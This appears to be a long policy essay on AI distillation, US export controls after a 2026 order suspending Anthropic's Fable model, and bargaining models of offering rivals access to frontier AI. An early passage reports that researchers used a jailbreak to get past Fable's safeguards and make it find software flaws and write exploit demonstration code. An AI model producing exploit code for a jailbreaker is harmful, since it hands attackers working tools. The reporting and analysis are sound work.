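Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no supporting facts, and six days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for them in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. The order was also broader than the stated risk, since it barred Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians.

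Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which was that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

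Anthropic later tested its claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards, old and new, were very strong. If Anthropic's test was sound, then for the reported flaws at least, the order only kept from China what a Chinese model could already do.

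Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier that year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. When the order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that it proved the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking skills. But two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few partners. So the government was not concerned only about Anthropic, though it treated OpenAI more gently.

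None of the published accounts of the letter mentions copying. The lifting of the order is further evidence that the government was worried about something else. Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. A filter against hacking does not stop a customer from collecting Fable's answers on contract law or mathematics, so the settlement would have made little sense if the government had feared distillation.

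### How distillation entered the argument

Lawyers raised distillation because it might have helped the government defend the order. Export law covers the release of technology, but a Fable customer never receives the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggested that the Commerce Department might argue that customers can train their own models on Fable's replies, so giving them access amounts to releasing the model.

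The essay argued that this answer is weak. Under the export rules, the mere possibility of obtaining technology does not count as a release. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program also doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like its source code from it.

The open experiments with student models support part of the argument the government may be making. But a student trained on a thousand of Fable's solutions would get better at one kind of task, and its owner would still not have a model equivalent to Fable.

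The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department power over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department clearly had that power already. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

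Officials later described the order in broader terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Dissemination could include copying, but he did not say that it did. He added that companies now knew the bureau could limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process for showing them to the government before release.

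### OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba-linked users

In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba. OpenAI said at the time that it suspected distillation and had reported the activity to the government. That same month, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running its largest copying campaign.

The public learned of the suspension only in July, after the Financial Times asked OpenAI about its sales to Chinese groups. The question gave OpenAI a reason to mention it, to show that it monitored those customers. Press accounts don't give the number of users or requests, or make clear whether any of the suspended users worked for Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which had bought OpenAI's services openly.

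### Who can still buy access

OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had sold AI access to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military, which Alibaba is disputing in court. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, the sales were legal because American controls apply to particular companies and places, and Singapore isn't a restricted location.

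| Company | Hong Kong | Chinese-owned companies in Singapore | The company's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sells | Sells, under terms that ban distillation | Skilled attackers can get around geographic limits |
| OpenAI | Does not sell | Sells to some | "We don't think nationality alone should decide access" |
| Anthropic | Does not sell | Refuses if Chinese companies own more than half | Chinese law can compel a company wherever it operates |

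Google and OpenAI earn money from these sales, so their arguments also suit their commercial interests. Google is right that geographic limits are easy to avoid, but this doesn't explain why it should sell to the subsidiaries. OpenAI gave another reason, that it would rather see more of the world use AI shaped by democratic values than AI controlled by authoritarian governments. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, thinks no company headquartered in China should have advanced American models, wherever it operates.

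OpenAI's approach has the advantage of identifying the customer. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary suddenly sends 100,000 similar programming questions, OpenAI can see which company sent them, whereas if Alibaba's engineers used 1,000 accounts in other people's names, OpenAI would first have to link those accounts to Alibaba.

Once Anthropic establishes that Alibaba controls an account, it can close the account without showing that anyone trained a model on Claude's answers. Google has to show a breach of its terms, which is harder.

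There is no public comparison of how much copying each policy allows. Anthropic has the strictest rule and has reported the largest campaigns, but it has also published more about copying than its competitors. Its models are especially good at programming, the skill that most of the reported campaigns targeted, so they may attract more copiers.

### Whether the copying stopped

Microsoft's researchers noticed the suspected DeepSeek group a few months after OpenAI's block began. Anthropic reported the first three campaigns less than six months after its ownership rule, and a larger one, which it linked to Alibaba, followed that spring. OpenAI suspended the Alibaba users in June, and attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning peaked in July. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found a related group of more than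 15,000 users.

Copying continued into the autumn despite the withdrawals. In November OpenAI said it was acting each week against between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying campaigns. Companies find more when they look harder, so these figures don't prove that copying grew.

The bans probably changed how Chinese laboratories got access. A company that can't open an account in its own name has to use a reseller, a false identity or someone else's saved conversations. These routes take time and money, and they make the buyer harder to identify. OpenAI responded with rules that took effect on 20 November 2026, which require its approval for routers and other services that pass customers straight through to its models, but not for applications that only use a model for a feature of their own.

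For 18 days, switching off Fable stopped everyone from copying it, including Moonshot, which the White House later accused of distilling it. This worked only because nobody could use Fable. Other Claude models stayed on sale throughout.

### Who else lost access

An order aimed at foreigners cut off every user of Fable, a model that Anthropic said was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Allies lost some of their ability to defend their computer systems, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The order also barred some of the staff best placed to fix the jailbreak. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff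 at the leading laboratories at up to 70%, though the order did not cover those who had become citizens or permanent residents.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order also helped China by showing foreign customers that they could lose access to American models overnight. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could download it across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese laboratory also promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence.

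That can be true only of the advertising and perhaps the timing, since no one trains a large model in a day. They also point out that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a popular service for routing requests to AI models, in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June 2026, and price probably explains much of it. Still, a hospital in Brazil that lost Fable for 18 days has a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve.

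Stricter account checks may also have caught honest people. On 8 November many users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, found that most of the complaints came from people who had resold credits, shared accounts or given others access to OpenAI's service. Some users said they had done none of these things, including one who said they had only used the free version to read academic papers. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the article appeared, so any link with distillation is a guess.

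### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should learn from its experience with spyware, software that lets a government secretly read someone's phone. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they control exports of weapons and of goods with civilian and military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely.

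Spyware companies responded by setting up subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales. The Council sees the same weakness in AI controls that name particular companies or countries, because a Chinese group can buy through Singapore. It recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their owners, and that officials track the managers and owners of restricted companies as well as the companies themselves. It also recommends that Washington screen investment in AI used for hacking and get allies to help.

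The comparison works well for subsidiaries. Alibaba's Singapore company does not hide its owner, so a disclosure rule would identify it immediately. Anthropic's 50% threshold already works this way, and because Google and OpenAI are American, Congress could require them to adopt it without Singapore's help.

Controls on sellers should work better for AI than they did for spyware. Spyware sellers avoid the rules because they want the sale, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't want to sell to copiers. The few companies with frontier models can also see every query they answer, and they can't move abroad as easily as a small software company. Requiring ownership forms and tracking individual managers would work less well against copying, however, because the buyers are the ones evading the rules. A laboratory that uses stolen or invented identities won't tell the truth on an ownership form. Tracking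 managers wouldn't reveal it either, unless investigators had already linked the accounts to a laboratory, as Anthropic did with some of DeepSeek's researchers.

A government that loses its spyware supplier will gradually lose the ability to break into phones, because phone makers repair the flaws that the software relies on. A laboratory that loses access to Claude, however, keeps whatever its model has already learned from it.

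## Does leakage make an access offer self-defeating?

Leakage weakens an access offer that relies on the threat of withdrawal, because a rival that has already copied most of what it wanted loses little when access ends. It does less harm to an offer meant only to make the rival less afraid, and may even help, since the leading state can't take back skills the rival has copied. Whether the offer is worth making also depends on how much access lowers the chance of conflict and how much a month of lead is worth, and nobody has measured either.

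### The case for offering access

War is costly, so two states heading for one could both do better by agreeing beforehand on something close to its likely result. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that rational states miss such bargains for two main reasons. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so the other side misjudges them. Or they may see a bargain that suits them both but can't bind themselves to it, which he called a commitment problem.

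Access could make a rival less likely to misjudge the leader's strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would not dare to attack, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at 50%. Fearon points out that Japan could not have corrected the Russians' mistake without endangering its own war plan. A rival's engineers who use the leading model every day can judge much of the leader's strength for themselves, although they learn nothing about models the leader withholds.

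The larger argument for access is that it could reduce what a rival expects to lose by coming second. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that if the promise to share the gains from AI were credible, a lagging state could do better by cutting its own investment and taking its share than by running a risky race. They think a state with an extremely dominant position might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. They add that such an offer would face greater political and security obstacles than sharing with countries that are not competitors.

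They also cite "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that borrows from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology. Members would commit to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk frontier models from states outside the group. The proposal therefore supports sharing with countries that accept the rules, but gives less support to offering access to a rival that has accepted none of them.

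### Why a rival might act before it falls behind

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a state whose power is declining does better to fight than to wait. Suppose the leading state and its rival are dividing benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of them. The rival has a 50% chance of winning today, so it can expect 40 a year from fighting. It also expects AI to raise the leader's chance of winning to 80% soon. The leader could then expect 64 a year from fighting and would accept nothing less, leaving the rival at most 36. The rival therefore does better by attacking now. Both states would prefer a lasting even split, which would give each of them 50, but the leader can't bind itself to one, and it would have good reason to demand more once it was stronger.

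For states that care mainly about the long run, the declining state attacks if

$$S(1-d) > d$$

Here S is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20%, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points, and the rival in the example faces a rise of 30. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even if it expects no attack.

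*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Powell's formula gives some reason to doubt this for nuclear powers. If a war destroyed half of what both states value, the leader's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points to justify it, which is impossible. The argument fits less destructive acts better, such as sabotaging a data centre. If an attack destroyed only 5% of what both states value, a rise of a little over 5 points would justify it. But sabotage may only delay the leader, whereas the war in Powell's model settles the division for good.

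Historians disagree about how often such fears have caused wars. Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who thinks preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

Access through an API improves the rival's income more than its bargaining position, because the leader can still cut off that access. The rival's hospitals might treat patients better with the leading model, while its generals might worry as much as before. The argument for access is therefore stronger if the rival mainly fears poverty than if it mainly fears coercion.

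### What the offer costs in lead

One objection is that an access offer gives away too much of the leader's advantage to be justified by the reassurance it provides. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, which found that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%. The article argues that distillation undercuts the chip controls meant to preserve that advantage. It calls for penalties on unauthorised copying and doesn't discuss access offers, but its reasoning applies to them as well.

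An invented example shows what the objection depends on. Suppose a conflict would cost the leading state 1,000, in whatever units it prefers, and offering access lowers the chance of conflict from 5% to 4%. The expected cost falls from 50 to 40, a gain of 10. If a month of lead is worth 20, the offer pays as long as it causes less than half a month of extra leakage. In general, the most leakage the offer can bear, in months, is

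$$m = \frac{\Delta p \times C}{v}$$

where Δp is the fall in the chance of conflict, C is the cost of the conflict and v is the value of a month of lead. Small changes in these guesses alter the answer a great deal.

| Chance of conflict | Cost of conflict | Value of a month of lead | Most leakage the offer can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 5% to 4% | 1,000 | 20 | Half a month |
| Falls from 5% to 4% | 10,000 | 20 | Five months |
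| Falls from 5% to 4.9% | 1,000 | 20 | About a day and a half |
| Falls from 5% to 4% | 1,000 | 100 | About three days |

No source estimates any of the three inputs. People who think a war over AI is plausible and would be catastrophic will accept several months of leakage, while those who think access would barely affect the risk of war will reject almost any leakage.

The most important reply is that only the extra leakage caused by the offer counts. Suppose the leader already loses three months to transfer stations and false accounts, and would lose 3.4 months with an official offer. The offer adds 0.4 months of leakage, a loss of 8 against a gain of 10. A critic who counted all 3.4 months against the offer would put the loss at 68 and reject it.

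How much an official offer would add to leakage is uncertain. The laboratories could question the model openly and in bulk, without paying resellers or replacing banned accounts. They might also collect the conversations that their country's factories and hospitals have with the model, which would cover skills they hadn't thought to ask about. But the provider would know who its customers were, and the leading state could require the rival to shut down its transfer stations. If the rival complied, total leakage might even fall.

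The amount of copying without an offer can also change. If the providers' newer defences work outside their own tests, transfer stations will yield less, and the same offer will add more copying.

Another reply is that a student model normally trails its teacher, which would limit the damage. If copying usually leaves the rival four months behind, an offer could cut a twelve-month lead to four months, but not eliminate it. But Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that has caught up can more easily leap ahead later with an invention of its own.

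The example also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which is probably wrong. Epoch expects the leading companies to gain more over the next few years from running their best models on their own research. If a state were six months from automating most of that research, it might value the last two months far more than the first two. A state that lost little by making an offer one year could therefore lose a great deal by making the same offer the next.

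### Whether the threat to end access still works

A leading state may want something from a rival in return for access, such as a promise to accept limits on training or not to steal weights. It can then threaten to end access if the rival breaks the promise. The objection is that the rival keeps what it has already copied, so the threat is weaker.

The benefit-sharing literature doesn't make this argument about distillation, but Fearon describes a similar problem with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. A copied skill also strengthens its holder in the next negotiation, and the giver can't take it back.

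Suppose access is worth B = 100 to the rival, and breaking the deal would gain it D = 40. After a cut-off it retains a share r of the value of access. If it keeps the deal, it has 100. If it breaks the deal, it has the retained share plus 40. It therefore stays only if

$$(1-r)B > D$$

With these numbers, a rival stays in the deal only if r is below 0.6. A rival that would retain 30% would have 70 after breaking the deal, so it stays, while one that would retain 70% would have 110, so it leaves.

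The leader could try to restore the threat by offering more valuable access. If access were worth B = 200 and D remained at 40, the rival would stay at any r below 0.8. But better access usually supplies better training material too, so r might rise along with B.

The rival's retained share depends partly on how quickly copied skills go out of date, and they do so faster when the leader's models improve faster. Suppose access would be worth 25 a year for four years, and after a cut-off the copied skills supply 80%, 40%, 20% and 10% of that value in successive years. The rival then retains 37.5 out of 100, well below the limit of 60, even though it loses little in the first year.

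Computing power also limits what the rival can keep after a cut-off, because API customers use the provider's chips as well as its model. If the rival's clinics had been sending ten million queries a day to the leading model, the rival would need enough chips of its own to answer them, even if its student model matched the leading model on tests. For a country short of chips, r could be much lower than an estimate based on test scores.

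The grey market raises r. After losing official access, the rival's laboratories could go back to transfer stations, as Chinese laboratories apparently did after earlier withdrawals. Suppose the rival would retain 35 from copied skills and could still get 30 through transfer stations. It would keep 65 and break the deal. Without the transfer stations, it would keep only 35 and stay. So when unofficial copying is heavy, an access offer adds little leakage, but the leader's threat to withdraw access is also weaker.

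No published study estimates r, and nobody has converted the student models' test scores into a share of what a country would gain from using a frontier model.

### Whether the rival would believe the promise

The last objection is that the rival won't trust the offer to last. The leading state can foresee that its lead will shrink as the rival copies its models, which gives it a reason to end access early. The rival can foresee this too, so it keeps preparing for access to end, and the offer reassures neither side.

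Powell gives a more general reason for doubt. A state that is getting stronger can credibly promise only what it would still be willing to give once it is stronger. A leading state might sincerely intend to share its models for 20 years, then find in the fifth year that it could demand concessions for them. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states might renege on promises to share, which could leave a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. China also has a recent example to consider, since the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for allies and Americans as well.

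Distrust also weakens the threat to end access. If the rival thinks access will continue with probability s even if it behaves well, it has less to lose by breaking the deal. It stays only if

$$s(1-r)B > D$$

With B = 100 and D = 40 again, a rival that retains 10% needs to believe access is at least 45% likely to last. A rival that retains 50% needs to be more than 80% confident that access will last. The threat is almost useless when leakage is heavy and the rival doubts the promise.

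For an offer meant only as reassurance, leakage partly makes up for distrust. The rival expects to gain rB whatever happens and the rest only if the leader keeps its word, which gives

$$rB + s(1-r)B$$

Suppose the rival thinks the promise of access has only a 20% chance of lasting. If it would keep 70% of the value after losing access, the offer is still worth 76 out of 100 to it. If it would keep 10%, the offer is worth 28. A rival that copies a lot keeps most of the gain even if the promise fails, so it has less need to trust the leader. For a conditional bargain, it can therefore be a serious problem both that copied skills last too long and that nobody will believe the promise. If the offer is meant only to reassure, however, each objection weakens the other.

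The leading state could also make its promise harder to break. Fearon notes that leaders can make statements credible by exposing themselves to political harm at home if the statements prove false. A law guaranteeing access for ten years, or contracts that oblige the leading state's companies to pay large damages for breach, might have this effect. A later government could repeal the law, but it would have to do so publicly.

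The uncertainty that follows a leadership transition or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman. That finding concerns limits on weapons, so it gives only modest reason to expect the same of agreements to share AI.

### The comparison with arms control

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame the inspections that such agreements need. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states make no agreement.

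Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s, although it had by then suspended its banned weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that the programmes were over, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each state could count through espionage.

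An access offer faces a similar problem. The access has to be good enough to matter to the rival, but the rival's laboratories must learn so little from it that the leader doesn't regret the offer. If every improvement in access adds a lot of leakage, no level of access will suit both states.

Coe and Vaynman found that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would lose nothing by trying, because it would discover cheating quickly enough to respond as it would have without a deal. An access offer is worse in this respect, because the state making it loses something through leakage, which changes the balance of power even while both sides keep their promises.

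Their argument applies more directly to what the leader might ask in return. If the rival promised to limit its own training, the leader would want to inspect its data centres, and the rival might fear that inspectors would learn its other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because warships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian ships. AI training is hard to limit for a similar reason, since similar chips can train a model for factories or for the army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies this dilemma across technologies, in cases where states want to limit a military use without losing a valuable civilian one.

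A promise not to distil would be harder still to check. Researchers trained one strong mathematics student in fewer than 48 GPU-hours, which no inspector is likely to notice. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a punishment deters cheating only in proportion to the chance of detection, and the same adjustment works for the earlier example. If the leader catches a breach with probability q, a rival that trusts the promise stays only if

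$$q(1-r)B > D$$

If the leader catches 80% of breaches, r has to be below 0.5 instead of 0.6 for the rival to keep the deal. If the leader catches 40%, the rival breaks the deal even if it would retain nothing.

Some kinds of cooperation carry less risk than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses AI safety research by whether working together would advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. The first risk is hard to avoid when the shared product is a frontier model, because the model is itself a capability.

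### When leakage reassures

Fearon observed that a state growing stronger may have reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Other powers expected a state that had gained territory to let them make gains too, which gave them less reason to start a preventive war.

Leakage could work in the same way. In Powell's example, the rival attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 50% to 20%. If skills copied from the leader's models kept its chance from falling below 30%, the leader could get 56 a year by fighting, so the rival could keep 44. The rival would then prefer peace, since attacking now would bring it only 40. The leader would also gain, because without leakage the rival would attack before the leader could get 64 a year, leaving the leader expecting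 40.

On this view, copied skills work where a promise of access fails, because the leader can't take them back later. This argument extends Fearon and Powell's reasoning about military power in general to AI, which they did not discuss. It also assumes that distilled skills affect the rival's bargaining power, which is plausible for a model that can find flaws in software but much less so for one that is good at contest mathematics.

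Dennis and colleagues report a contrary result from models of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in some of which sharing technology can intensify a race. A state that is far behind may not bother to compete, but may join in if sharing brings it within reach of winning. This matters less for China, whose laboratories are already competing, though a Chinese laboratory that thought it had nearly caught up might still spend more or cut short its safety tests.

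A leader might also worry that a stronger rival will demand more, then use each concession to extract another. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of power. If each piece of land changes the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight, and one gradually cedes territory to the other. War can break out if one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. In Powell's version, that change has to be at least 25 percentage points for war to occur when fighting destroys 20% of the benefits.

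Distillation usually transfers skills one field at a time, which resembles the gradual case. The exception would be a skill with sudden military importance. For example, a leader that shared a model able to break into most of the world's computer systems would give its rivals a military advantage all at once.

All this assumes that the rival would settle for a share. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s, hoping to find terms that would satisfy Hitler. As British leaders learned more about his aims, they became more convinced that they would rather fight than accept those aims. Just Security cites a 2025 American intelligence assessment that China has a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". If that is China's firm aim, access to American models won't satisfy China. But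 the assessment comes from China's competitor, and a state may want to lead partly because it fears what the leader would do to it.

### What withholding costs

Refusing access has its own risks. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that weak but rising states have started major wars, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Fearon's and Powell's models predict instead that such states would keep the peace while they grew stronger. In the summer of 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later.

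Japan was already fighting in China, so the embargo was not the only cause of the war. But the example is a warning both to those who would withhold AI access from rivals and to those who would offer it. A state that can't get something vital may take risks to obtain it, and Japan did so after losing a supply it had come to depend on. If a later government withdrew an access offer during a dispute, that could be more dangerous than never having made the offer.

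Withholding may also widen the gap. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that China will narrow its disadvantage much in the next two to three years, because American companies are building very large data centres while export controls restrict Chinese ones. In Powell's model, shifts in power lead to war when they are large and rapid. A leader that keeps its models from a rival therefore gives the rival more reason to attack early. This argument depends on the assumption that the rival would consider an attack.

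Sanctions for copying would add another risk. Just Security supports them but warns that China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. The leading state could avoid this risk by not offering access.

Withholding official access also doesn't stop leakage through unofficial channels. In the example where the leader already loses three months to transfer stations, refusing to make an offer prevents only the extra 0.4-month loss. The leader still loses the three months, worth 60 on the same assumptions, and the rival has promised nothing in exchange. If better defences could cut that loss to one month, the leader would gain 40, four times what it gains from the lower risk of conflict. The leader can both make an offer and improve its defences, but an offer that required it to relax those defences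 would probably leave it worse off.

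## Which forms of access leak least, and would a rival accept them?

A finished result, such as a drug candidate or a repaired piece of software, leaks much less than a general model that the rival can question freely. It is also less useful to the rival, which has to come back to the leader with every new problem. Many measures that make a general model harder to copy also give the rival reasons to distrust it. There is no public sign that Washington or Beijing has formally proposed giving China access to American frontier models, and the only reported request was informal and failed.

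### Five forms an offer could take

The entries in the table are inferences from the copying experiments and from what companies have done with restricted models, because no state is known to have made such an offer to a rival.

| Form of offer | What the rival could copy | How useful it would be | How easily the leader could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results | Little, unless it receives thousands of similar results | High for a few problems, none for daily work | It can stop new results but can't take back old ones |
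| Narrow tools | Most of one skill | High in one field | At once, though a copy would survive |
| General model with hidden reasoning and usage caps | Much of its skill at programming and using tools, less of its reasoning | Highest | At once, though copied skills would survive |
| Older general model | The older model's skills, but nothing newer | Depends on how far behind the rival is | At once if the leader runs it, never if the rival has the weights |
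| General model in a jointly inspected data centre | As much as from any hosted model, and perhaps the weights | High, even for sensitive work | Slowly, if the agreement requires notice |

Suppose the leader's model designs a molecule that may treat a lung disease, and the leader gives the rival the molecule's structure. The rival's chemists can make the molecule and study why it works, but they can't see the candidates the model rejected or ask the model for a drug against another disease. A repaired program reveals more, because finished code shows much of the method. If the leader shared thousands of repairs, the rival could train a model on the faulty and corrected versions.

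Some finished results already reach everyone. According to Lawfare, Mozilla reported fixing 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after Anthropic gave it access to Claude Mythos. People in China who install the repaired browser benefit without using Mythos.

Chinese officials want more than this, arguing that China needs models like Mythos to find flaws in the software behind its own critical infrastructure, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. To get finished repairs for its power grid, China would have to show the grid's software to an American company. The same article cites former American officials who said Washington hopes its intelligence agencies can use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. In cybersecurity, supplying only finished repairs would best protect the leader's model but would also expose the most about the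 rival.

For the threat of withdrawal to work, access must also be worth more to the rival than what it would gain by breaking the deal. In the earlier example, that gain is 40. If finished results were worth only 30 to the rival, it would break the deal even if it had copied nothing.

A narrow tool does one job, such as reading chest scans for signs of tuberculosis. The rival could probably copy most of that skill, because every query concerns the same subject and a small student model can learn a lot about one task from roughly a thousand examples. If the tool returned a probability for each possible diagnosis, the rival would also have the soft targets that Hinton and colleagues used. The leader could return only the most likely diagnosis, but then doctors couldn't see how sure the tool was. The copied skill wouldn't help the rival break into computers, so the leader might accept the loss.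 A tool that finds software flaws is just as narrow, but attackers can use its answers as easily as defenders can.

Usage caps on a general model do little to prevent copying. If the leader allowed the rival's institutions ten million queries a day, a laboratory could collect a thousand solutions with 0.01% of one day's allowance. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba would take about three days. A separate cap for each institution would work better, because a hospital that suddenly asked 5,000 programming questions a day would stand out.

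High prices would not stop a laboratory either. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic planned to charge approved users $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. At that price, 16 million exchanges of 3,000 tokens would cost $6 million. A frontier laboratory could afford that more easily than a provincial hospital could afford daily use.

An older model is useful for building AI only if it is better than the rival's own. In May 2026 some American officials thought that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had extended America's lead over China to between nine months and a year, according to La Nación. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. Access to GPT-5.5 would therefore have been much less useful to Moonshot in July than in May, though Chinese businesses would still have gained the use of American chips, which are scarce in China. A more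 recent model would be more useful, but distilling it would also bring the rival closer to the frontier.

President Trump has suggested a similar delay for chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he told Fox News the United States could let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A delay that long would make little sense for models while Chinese laboratories trail by months.

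A jointly inspected data centre would do more to reduce distrust than to prevent copying. The rival's inspectors could check that the rival's users get the same model as everyone else and that nobody reads their questions, while the leader's inspectors could make sure that nobody takes the weights. The rival would still receive the model's answers and could train on them.

Inspectors can learn a lot without receiving the weights. Before releasing a model, Chinese developers submit a set of tests to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They give it API access and test accounts but historically have not had to hand over weights, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But to confirm that a hospital is using the same model they tested, inspectors would need to examine the machines running it. That raises the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms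 control, that an inspector who sees enough to check a system may also see enough to help steal from it.

Choosing a location would also be difficult. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but according to HeadTopics it exempts companies with American headquarters. The easiest way to build such a centre in Singapore would therefore be under American ownership, which Beijing might not consider neutral. An agreement could reassure China by requiring 90 days' notice before a shutdown, but Chinese laboratories would then have three months to collect as many answers as they could.

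### What the restricted releases show

American companies already give their strongest models to some users and not others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but gave it only to the American government and more than 40 companies and organisations, because it was so good at finding software flaws. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the programme, Project Glasswing, had since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In September it also limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

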